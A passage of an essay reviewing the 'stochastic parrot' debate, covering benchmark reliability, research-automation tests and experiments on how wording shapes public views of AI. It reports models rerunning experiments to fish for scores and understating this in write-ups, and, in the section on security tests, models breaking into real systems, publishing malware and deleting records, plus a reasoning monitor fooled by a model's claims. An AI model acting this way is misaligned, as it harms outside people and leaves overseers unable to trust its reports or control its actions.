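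Sceptics have stronger evidence from questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

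The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

One slip lowers this score a lot. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times, and the fourth correctly five times out of six. It has given 23 right answers out of 24, or about 96%. For each question, the researchers calculate the probability that four answers drawn from the six are all correct. On the fourth question, the wrong answer has to be one of the two left out of the draw, which happens a third of the time. The score for the family is therefore

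1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 ≈ 33%.

This is harsh, but it's a sensible way to judge software that will do a simple job thousands of times with nobody watching.

Bowman's warning also applies to this test, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a small panel had got wrong. The scores therefore don't measure how often LLMs fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues do explain how they chose the questions, though, and 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting them. They also gave each original question to four people and dropped it if fewer than three solved it.

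Even on the remaining questions, those people were right only 90.8% of the time, less than the best models scored on a single try. Nobody asked a person the same thing repeatedly, but someone with a 90.8% chance on each question in a family would get all four right about 68% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The exam therefore doesn't show that the best LLMs are less reliable than people.

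The results do show that people and models are unreliable on different kinds of question. People did worst on the mathematical and verbal questions and best on the ones about pictures. Models did the opposite, and across 19 kinds of question their scores and people's had a correlation of −0.64. It is safe to assume that a person who can prove theorems can also count the mugs in a picture, but assuming the same of an LLM could lead to serious mistakes.

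About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Only about 8% looked like parroting, where the model gave the answer to the well-known version of a riddle the researchers had altered, or accepted a false premise. These shares are approximate because another LLM sorted the errors. More reasoning didn't help much with visual questions. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical questions but only 3.1 on visual ones.

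Cheap models did far worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 69% of the time on a single try, but its score for getting 16 in a row right was 18.6%. A company that reads about Astra and then buys a model like Flash-Lite will find it less reliable than it expected.

### Research that nobody has marked

LLMs also do worse when a task has no strict marker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training LLMs that would match the gains from a method in a recent paper the models had never seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips, worth thousands of dollars. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

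Both models wrote up their work as if it had gone better than it did. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Two newer models had probably come across the paper in their training data. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it, which is quite close to what people mean when they call AI a parrot.

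This was a single, demanding task. Epoch chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts to invent one presumably fail too. Owen and Bye also call recent progress "exceptionally fast". But other evidence also indicates that the best models still fall short at this sort of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues from two case studies that benchmarks overstate research ability because they mostly contain narrow tasks with easily checked results.

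The contrast with mathematics makes sense because the proof checker Lean rejects a proof with one bad step, no matter how many times someone submits it. But anyone who keeps repeating a noisy experiment will eventually get a favorable result. Lin makes the related point that AI search works best when a program can score each attempt against explicit criteria.

The claim that AI "can't do that" is still true of some tasks, but may not be for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

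### What Bender and Bubeck disagreed about

These scores don't settle whether an LLM understands anything. Bender and Sébastien Bubeck debated that question in March 2025, and the Computer History Museum's account shows that they agreed on more than the title "Parrots vs. Sparks" suggests.

Bender repeated her argument that LLMs learn only the form of language, whereas people also use context and cues from the speaker, and that users interpret what the models produce. She said the claim that LLMs understand is extraordinary and wanted extraordinary evidence for it, including access to the training data. In her view, text that looks like reasoning shows only how closely the system models that data.

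Bubeck answered that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". He was impressed by how fast benchmark scores had risen, but didn't think they showed understanding either. He said people have to judge that by talking to the system and seeing how deep it can go, and suggested they ask whether it had helped *them* understand more. By the end he called LLMs both parrot and spark, and said the balance was shifting.

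Neither debater would let a benchmark decide the matter, so each can accept every result from 2026 without giving up anything. The Riemann proof doesn't refute Bender on meaning, because a proof-checker tests only form, that is, whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof also fits poorly with Bubeck's prediction that people wouldn't accept a mathematical breakthrough by an LLM until they fully understood it. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Romero still thinks it safe to say that the hypothesis is true, though nobody yet knows why.

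Changes in training have done more than any benchmark score to weaken the claim that models don't learn meaning. Many current models learn from images as well as text, so Bender and Koller's argument about models trained on form alone doesn't apply to them. Their Java example also fits less well now that training depends partly on whether a model's code works and agents can read the output of their own programs. For code, at least, models now have some access to the link between inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller called meaning. The view that real understanding requires a body or an intention to communicate is philosophically respectable, but it gives no reason to expect models to translate badly.

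One claim Bender made in the debate can be tested against evidence. She urged people in education, health care and law to refuse synthetic text because it is "worse than nothing". Lin describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without, which could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their views, and doctors were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% without AI. These results contradict Bender's claim, although written cases are tidier than real patients.

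### Errors in both directions

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, thinks slogans such as "stochastic parrot" began as careful analogies and turned into "folk theories" when people reused them as complete accounts of LLMs. Lin's paper sorts the resulting mistakes into six misconceptions, some of which overstate what AI is.

Three of these claims come mainly from people who play LLMs down. The first is that LLMs must be incompetent because they predict the next token. The second is that they can produce only the average of the internet. Lin replies that a model learns a range of possible continuations, and that bland answers usually reflect how a company has set up its product. The third is that LLMs just memorise. They do reproduce some passages word for word, which is a problem for privacy and copyright, but most of what they write is new combinations.

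Other misconceptions come in opposite pairs. Some users believe that a chatbot learns from everything they tell it, and others believe that it keeps nothing. In fact, ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters, but the current conversation stays available for a while, and the company may store logs or a user profile elsewhere. Someone who believes that the chatbot keeps nothing might paste in a patient's records. Lin finds a similar pair in the beliefs that LLMs think as humans do and that they understand nothing at all.

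Safety training changes the model itself. The remaining misconception is that it is a removable filter on top of a neutral model. Lin's counterexample is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids certain political subjects. Some of the censorship is in filters on the company's servers, but some is in the model's parameters, and people who download the model have to retrain or edit it to remove that part.

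These mistakes appear in official rules. The Association for Psychological Science tells its authors that LLMs can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats the two kinds of plausibility as opposites, when scientific plausibility depends on the system and on whether someone has checked the result. The opposite error has come up in a legal case. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information a chatbot gave a passenger, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be responsible for its own actions.

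Lin proposes that LLMs have "functional understanding", meaning they can use information appropriately across tasks, but not human-like understanding. This distinction is useful to policy writers because they can test the functional part. It doesn't settle the dispute between Bender and Bubeck, because "functional understanding" is another name for good performance, and Lin's denial that LLMs have beliefs or experiences is as much a philosophical position as Bender's.

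### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four such cases. In each one, testers asked a Claude model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

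Claude Mythos 5 did the most damage. It needed an account on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. It first tried to get money for a phone number to register an email address. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and uploaded malicious software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

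An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company. It attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Someone who thinks of an LLM as autocomplete would not have planned for this. But the models showed terrible judgement, which Anthropic attributes to recklessness and biased reading of the evidence. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found no attempt to conceal it. All the models were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released products.

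The misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on a similar incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. These are the companies' own simulations, and Anthropic is cautious about how well such results carry over to the real world.

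The 2021 parrot paper warned that people who read fluent text automatically picture someone who means what it says. That warning still applies, for example to Anthropic's first account of the break-ins. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated them as closer to operational failures. The models had kept writing that they were in a simulation, so the company concluded that they believed it. By September it regretted making strong claims "about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". Some of its monitoring software had the same weakness. In a test, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

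If a hospital asks its AI agent why some records have disappeared, it will get a fluent explanation, but it should check the system's logs before believing it.

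## Whether wording changes what people believe about AI

People who object to "stochastic parrot" and people who object to words like "understands" both assume that wording changes what the public believes about AI. Nearly all the experiments on this have tested words that make AI sound human rather than dismissive ones.

### Human-like words in a neutral article

The most thorough test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026). Anthropomorphic language gives human traits to something that isn't human. The researchers collected 900 responses online from people in the United States between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 that passed a reading test.

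Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of news features and explainers, seven or eight pages long. Some people read about LLMs, and others read about recommendation systems, the software that picks what to show people on sites like Netflix. Hou and colleagues made two versions of each packet, with the same information in different words. Readers of one LLM packet learned that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the other learned that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

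The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind.

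They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two rival hypotheses. A factor of 10 for an effect means that the answers were ten times as likely if the text had an effect as if it had none. A factor near 1 barely favours either hypothesis, but a large factor in favour of no effect is evidence that the text did nothing, which an ordinary significance test can't provide.

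When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of their 13 measures. The exception, on whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. The catastrophe articles, however, made readers less positive about AI's impact on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324 for a change) and less confident in safety testing (a factor of 36.87). Even the smaller factor is strong evidence, enough to take someone from 50% to about 97% sure of a change.

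So content changed people's opinions in one sitting, but word choice had hardly any effect. A journalist who wants readers to take AI more or less seriously will probably have more influence by reporting what it has done recently than by changing the verbs used to describe it.

The evidence for this contrast is slightly weaker than it looks, because Hou and colleagues compared the catastrophe group only with its own earlier answers and asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading. The change in questions may explain some of the fall in confidence. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. The wording comparison doesn't have this problem, because readers of both versions answered the same questions.

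The catastrophe articles also had less effect on what people expect from AI than on how they feel about it. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed people's beliefs about humans losing control of AI, although that is the kind of risk such articles warn about. The evidence favoured no change, by a factor of 7.01, in beliefs about whether AI will replace human workers.

The finding on wording is also only moderately strong. With the technologies combined, 366 people read human-like text and 352 read plain text. By the usual formula, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations and will usually miss much smaller ones. For LLMs alone, which matter most in this debate, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one. The combined result also fits poorly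 with Petersen and Almor's finding, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that wording changes how people divide blame. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility, and found evidence against an effect on the ranking of any of them.

They also tested whether people pick up the language they read. Participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot before and after the reading, and an LLM counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Readers of the packet that described LLMs as thinking were no more likely to write that way than readers of the other LLM packet, with a Bayes factor of about 18 in favour of no difference.

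The experiment has three limits as evidence about dismissive descriptions. Hou and colleagues measured opinions once, straight after a single session. They chose neutral explainers so that an article's attitude to AI wouldn't hide the effect of its wording. None of the articles used a dismissive label.

The most serious limit is that the study did not test a label such as "stochastic parrot". Replacing "think" with "mechanisms" leaves an article's claims about AI more or less unchanged, but calling the system a parrot adds a claim. A dismissive label is therefore partly content, and the study found that content changed people's minds.

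### A choice between two products

Bender helped run an earlier experiment that reached a similar result. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice systems or two kinds of driverless vehicle. They wrote two short pitches for each product, one that described it in human-like terms and one that didn't. Every participant saw all eight pairs, with one product in each pair described each way. Some chose the product they would trust more for their own use, some chose the one likely to work better for users in general, and some answered both questions.

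The 954 participants chose the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51%) when thinking of their own use. That is close enough to half that chance could explain it. They also chose it 51% of the time when thinking of users in general.

The exceptions were recommendation systems and personal assistants, for which people tended to prefer the human-like pitches, and drones, for which they preferred the plain pitches in the first of the two rounds. Age was the only personal characteristic significantly linked to the choice, mostly because of people aged 61 to 65. The study tested five characteristics and two kinds of trust, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

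Participants' comments suggest that wording mattered so little because they were thinking about what could go wrong. One would "trust AI more to transport goods than people", and another picked a system for hobbies over one for finances because less was at stake. Many distrusted both products and chose the one that seemed less bad.

Those comments also point to a weakness in the design. Participants had to choose one product even if they trusted neither, so the experiment measured which they trusted more, not how much they trusted either. If years of human-like language had made people too trusting of everything sold as AI, this test wouldn't have detected it. But the result is still evidence against the simpler idea that a few human-like words make people trust a product, and Bender deserves credit for helping to publish it.

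### What people make of "next-word prediction"

No published experiment seems to have used "stochastic parrot", "autocomplete" or a similar label as its treatment. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closest, with three videos about LLMs, each under five minutes long. One presented LLMs as machines that "simply predict what word comes next", as in "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." Another presented them as tools and gave tips for using them. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who truly cares.

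In November 2024, the researchers showed 470 American adults who knew little about AI either one of these videos or no video. Participants then rated how capable LLMs are of 40 mental acts, from reasoning to feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else.

The machine video didn't lower these ratings compared with no video. People who had learned about next-word prediction felt better about LLMs than people who had seen no video (4.98 versus 4.48 on another seven-point scale), and were more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted.

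This suggests that telling people the basic fact of how LLMs work does little harm, even with "simply" in front of it. A slogan like "it's spicy autocomplete" may have a different effect, because someone who hears only that gets a dismissive description of the mechanism and no further information. The video also explained how the system picks up on context, and it ended by telling viewers that LLMs are transforming society.

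A second experiment, nine months later, tested behaviour as well as belief. Chen and colleagues gave 604 new participants eight obscure factual questions with answers from an invented LLM called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that divers could visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there was completely banned.

The companion video again raised people's beliefs about what LLMs can do, but people agreed with Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. People who had watched the machine video accepted consistent answers about as often as anyone else. When Theta contradicted itself, they accepted 57% of its answers, compared with an average of 62% across all four groups.

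This result is a small example of the caution that defenders of the parrot metaphor hope for. Viewers became warier of answers that deserved it without rejecting the rest, but they didn't become warier of false answers that were coherent. Overall, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), probably because they already had mistaken ideas about the questions.

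*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) also found that beliefs about AI can change without a matching change in behaviour. A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and takes their side. The researchers measured how people rated the chatbot, whether they thought they had been in the right in a personal conflict, and whether they meant to apologise. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but not its influence on their view of the conflict or their intention to apologise. A dismissive phrase could similarly lead someone to speak scornfully of AI without making them less likely to take its advice.

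### When "machine" is a compliment

Describing AI as a machine can also raise trust. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people in Germany an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some versions described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, and others as precise and objective. The machine-like wording increased trust, as did emphasising progress instead of risk. Silva Luna and colleagues think people expect machines to be systematic and accurate, so reminding them that something is a machine can make it more credible.

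In the second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot. Some got "Kai", which had a human face and a friendly manner, and others got "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip. The human-like version did better here because it gave people a stronger sense that someone was there. All these effects were modest, and the data should be read with some caution. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three-quarters of participants, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data.

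"InfoBot" and "spicy autocomplete" both describe the system as a machine, but they bring different machines to mind. People think of a calculator as reliable and of their phone's keyboard as error-prone. If labels work through such associations, "autocomplete" might make people doubt a system's reliability more than its power, which would be fairly sensible for anyone about to rely on a cheap chatbot.

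Other experiments changed a single word. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) tested whether people judge the same decision-making system differently under different names. According to *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, people see a system as more complex when it is called "AI" than when it is called an "algorithm" or a "computer". The same paper cites two earlier studies of software that screens job applicants. People preferred a human manager in the study that used the word "algorithm", but preferred the software in the one that used "AI". The wording may explain this, but the studies may also have differed in many other ways.

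In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) found that the label "trustworthy AI" made people more likely to believe that the AI in cars cares about their well-being, but didn't change how competent they thought it was.

Negative descriptions may also have less effect than positive ones. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which people used the same mental health chatbot after being told that it was caring, manipulative, or without motives. Most of those told it was caring agreed, but only 24% of those told it was manipulative thought it was malicious. If dismissive labels work the same way, people who hear one could discount it fairly quickly after using a chatbot that is plainly useful.

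### The comparisons people make themselves

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." in their own words, whereas an experiment can test a phrase that hardly anyone uses. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, the period in which "stochastic parrot" became a word of the year.

Software, and then the researchers, sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. In the largest groups, people compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). No group was for parrots or autocomplete. The closest was "mirror", for things that reflect or mimic people, which made up 4% of the answers and shrank as a share over time.

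Some respondents described AI in terms Bender might have used. One called it "a computer predicting the next word" with no understanding, and another compared it to a copy machine. Any who wrote "parrot" may have been grouped with the mirrors or with the animals, which made up 2% of answers. But the smallest group, "thief", had only 57 members, so even a fairly uncommon comparison could get its own group. The phrase "stochastic parrot" seems to be much better known among people who argue about AI than among the public.

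The answers also moved away from the dismissive phrases. The share that made AI sound human rose by 34% over the period, and the answers became 41% warmer by a measure based on the words people used. A similar measure of how competent they made AI sound fell by 8%. People increasingly compared AI to a friend or a teacher, and less often to a computer. If dismissive phrases were shaping how most Americans pictured AI, one would expect comparisons to machines to become more common, and comparisons to friends less so. The phrases may still have slowed the change, since nobody knows what people would have written without them.

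These comparisons correlate with people's attitudes. Age, gender, race, date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the comparisons, and how warm, competent and human they made AI sound, raised this to 21%. But people may call AI a friend because they already trust it, so the correlation doesn't show that the comparisons caused the trust.

Cheng and colleagues cite better evidence, from research on crime, that a metaphor can change minds. People who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city were more likely to support rehabilitation, while those who thought of it as a beast preying on the city leaned towards punishment. Both metaphors suggest a remedy, whereas calling AI a parrot suggests little about policy, except perhaps that it isn't urgent.

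### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries

Bender and Hanna's complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms is also about content. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either five headlines with short summaries about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, or no headlines. They then rated what AI could cause, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

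The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who saw the headlines also thought AI more capable of causing those harms. In the second, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. With or without the headlines, people thought AI more likely to cause bias, misinformation and job losses than a catastrophe.

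This is good evidence that readers can take on a new worry about AI without dropping an old one. It doesn't address Hanna's complaint about SB 1047, the Californian safety bill, because that complaint was about legislators, and it is much harder for a committee to pass two bills than for a reader to worry about two things.

After reading five headlines, people thought AI was more capable of doing serious damage. That belief is more directly relevant to preparedness than those changed by the longer articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment. If "AI could escape human control" can make people think AI is more capable of serious damage, "AI is only autocomplete" might well have the opposite effect, though nobody has tested this.

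### What a single session could miss

People usually hear "stochastic parrot" repeatedly, often from people they agree with or look up to, and any of this could make the phrase more influential than a single exposure in an experiment would.

Research on many other subjects has found that people rate a statement as truer when they have heard it before. The AI experiments provide no direct evidence of this. Chen and colleagues repeated their first experiment nine months later, but with new people, so the repeat showed that the companion video still worked, but not whether its effect on the first group had lasted. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that small effects build up.

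The cumulative effect of hearing a dismissive phrase repeatedly depends on how quickly the effect of each exposure fades. Suppose that hearing the phrase once lowers someone's estimate of AI's abilities by half a point out of 100, and that half of any effect wears off each week. With weekly exposure, the person's estimate will level off one point lower, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on adds up to 1. If nothing wears off, a year of weekly exposure will lower the estimate by 26 points. Researchers can't distinguish between these cases from a single session.

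Experience with AI probably makes the effect of wording fade faster. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, Chen and colleagues found that those who had already worked through answers from Theta, which was designed to be unreliable, gave LLMs lower ratings for abilities like reasoning and remembering. Using a good chatbot might similarly weaken the effect of a dismissive phrase, in which case the phrase would most influence people who rarely use AI.

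Group identity is harder to study because people can repeat a phrase to show which side they are on without thinking much about whether it's true. The evidence that they do this is mostly anecdotal, and includes the similar phrases that Kagan-Kans found in left-leaning magazines. Averages could also hide the effect of identity. If a label lowered estimates by five points among people who distrust technology companies and raised them by five among an equal number who resent the critics, the average would not change. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by political ideology, but their main results are averages over all participants.

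For more general evidence about trusted speakers, Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 review by Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell, which combined earlier persuasion studies on how much the source of a message matters. None of the main experiments on wording tested this for AI. Chen and colleagues used the same narrator for all three videos, and Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all their headlines in the style of the New York Times. These were sensible choices because they kept differences between speakers from affecting the results. But a phrase that has no effect on paid survey participants could still influence a health minister who hears it from a scientific adviser.

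### An experiment on the labels themselves

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Everyone would read the same short article about a company that uses an LLM to look for security flaws in its software, with some successes and some mistakes. The researchers would assign people at random to one of five versions:

1. The article calls the system "the language model" throughout.
2. It calls the system "a stochastic parrot" or "spicy autocomplete" several times instead.
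3. It uses the neutral name and adds a plain explanation of next-word prediction.
4. It calls the system "a digital genius".
5. It uses the neutral name and adds a recent test result.

The third version would separate the effect of a dismissive tone from the effect of describing the mechanism. The fifth would show how much a label affects beliefs compared with a fact.

Before and after reading, participants would estimate the chance that the best current LLM can do each of a dozen tasks, such as solving a research-level mathematics problem or counting the mugs in a photograph. Using the same tasks both times would avoid the problem with the safety questions in Hou and colleagues' experiment. Participants would also estimate how often the LLM would get each task right over repeated attempts. Because the researchers would already know how well the LLM performs, they could tell whether a label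 made people's beliefs more or less accurate. Calling a chatbot a parrot might make beliefs more accurate among people who had expected too much of it.

Participants would then divide an imaginary government budget among an appeals desk for people wrongly refused benefits, a programme to defend against hacking by AI, and road repairs. If the dismissive label shifted money from the defence programme to the roads, that would be much better evidence that the label harms preparedness than any rating of trust would be.

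The researchers would ask all these questions again a month later. In the meantime, half of each group would get a weekly newsletter that repeated the wording of the article they had read, and the other half would get one that didn't mention AI. To study the effect of trusted speakers, the researchers could randomly attribute the article to a university linguist, an AI company or no one. They would ask about political views and attitudes to technology companies at the start, and plan in advance to compare results across those views and attitudes.

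Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, half the size that Hou and colleagues could reliably detect, would take about 1,570 people in each group. Five groups would need about 7,850 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The study would need more people to compare the newsletters, speakers and political groups, and to make up for those who drop out before the end of the month.

If the dismissive label lowered people's estimates of what AI can do, and the effect lasted a month, that would be the first direct experimental support for Bowman's worry. If it mainly lowered their estimates of reliability, people who defend the phrase as a useful warning would have a good case. If the test result changed people's estimates much more than any of the labels did, both sides could spend less time arguing about the labels and more time publishing test results.

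## Whether people underestimate AI, and why

If dismissive phrases have misled people about AI, we would expect people to underestimate it. But someone can be right about what AI does today and badly wrong about what it will do in 2030, and the evidence on how people judge its current abilities looks quite different from the evidence on their forecasts.

### The public and Anthropic's staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what the American public and Anthropic's staff expect of AI. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults, and Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its own staff. Respondents said when they thought AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, whether or not any company would use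 it that way.

The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

The agreement between the public and AI developers about present systems is hard to reconcile with the view that slogans have blinded the public to what current AI can do. "Spicy autocomplete" describes chatbots as they are now, so if most people believed it, they should have rated today's systems much lower than the developers did.

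Anthropic's staff aren't a neutral standard. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a public company worth $1 trillion, so employees who own shares gain when other people think highly of AI. This bias strengthens the finding about the present, because if staff tend to overrate their own products and the public agrees with them, the public can't be underrating those products by much. But the bias makes the gap over 2030 harder to interpret, since some of it may be the staff's optimism.

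The agreement also doesn't prove that either group was right, since nobody checked the answers against test results. The public could answer "don't know", but the staff could not. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), between 12% and 21% of the public gave that answer, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those responses. If the people who know least about AI were the most likely to answer "don't know", the two groups agree only because the least informed were excluded. Including them would also lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% of all the adults asked that question.

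Three months after the survey, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but this is surely a discovery of that order, and it makes the staff's forecast look better than the public's. It doesn't settle the matter, because a mathematician also worked on the proof, and a discovery that needs years of laboratory work could take longer. The public's expectations were already rising, from 39% in the first survey to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the question in September.

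The widest gap was over people's own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of American workers said the same of theirs. This doesn't necessarily mean that workers underestimate AI. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, since American workers include nurses, roofers and bus drivers.

They also have very different experiences of AI. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot to reword emails has not seen AI used on that scale.

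Even so, the public expects a lot from AI. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, roughly double its usual rate, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Because the model is Anthropic's own, neither figure deserves much weight as a forecast, but people who thought AI was a toy would not have given answers that implied 5.4% growth.

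### Disliking AI is not the same as underrating it

Most polls measure how people feel about AI, which is a poor guide to how capable they think it is. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. Pew has also compared more than 5,000 adults with 1,000 AI experts. A summary of an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, posted by Robert Wiblin, describes the gap between the experts' optimism and the public's worry as "night and day". But one of the public's main fears was that nobody could control AI, which people wouldn't fear if they thought it was feeble.

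*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a similar mixture in an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 adults. Overall sentiment was on the negative side, at 42 out of 100, yet people expected AI to make the economy grow.

In late 2025, Anthropic's Public Record survey asked 51,993 Americans more directly about AI's ability. Oracore's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that 75% judged AI at least as good as humans at research, and 44% said the same of service and support. Nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even where they rated it highly. An employer could easily mistake that reluctance for a low opinion of the software.

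Some evidence suggests that people have underestimated the pace of change. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. They may be misremembering what they expected, but people who consider AI hype would not usually say this. Seven in ten thought AI would cut jobs. The university's April 2025 poll found that Americans expected job losses but workers didn't expect to lose their own jobs. If those workers were wrong, they underestimated their own risk rather than AI's effect on jobs overall.

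People who expect AI never to affect them much are probably the most likely to have taken dismissive slogans about AI literally. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a May 2026 Elon University survey in which 16% of American adults said they expected this. But a retired person with no use for a chatbot could give the same answer, and 63% said that AI already influenced their daily routine heavily or would within five years.

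### Expecting too much

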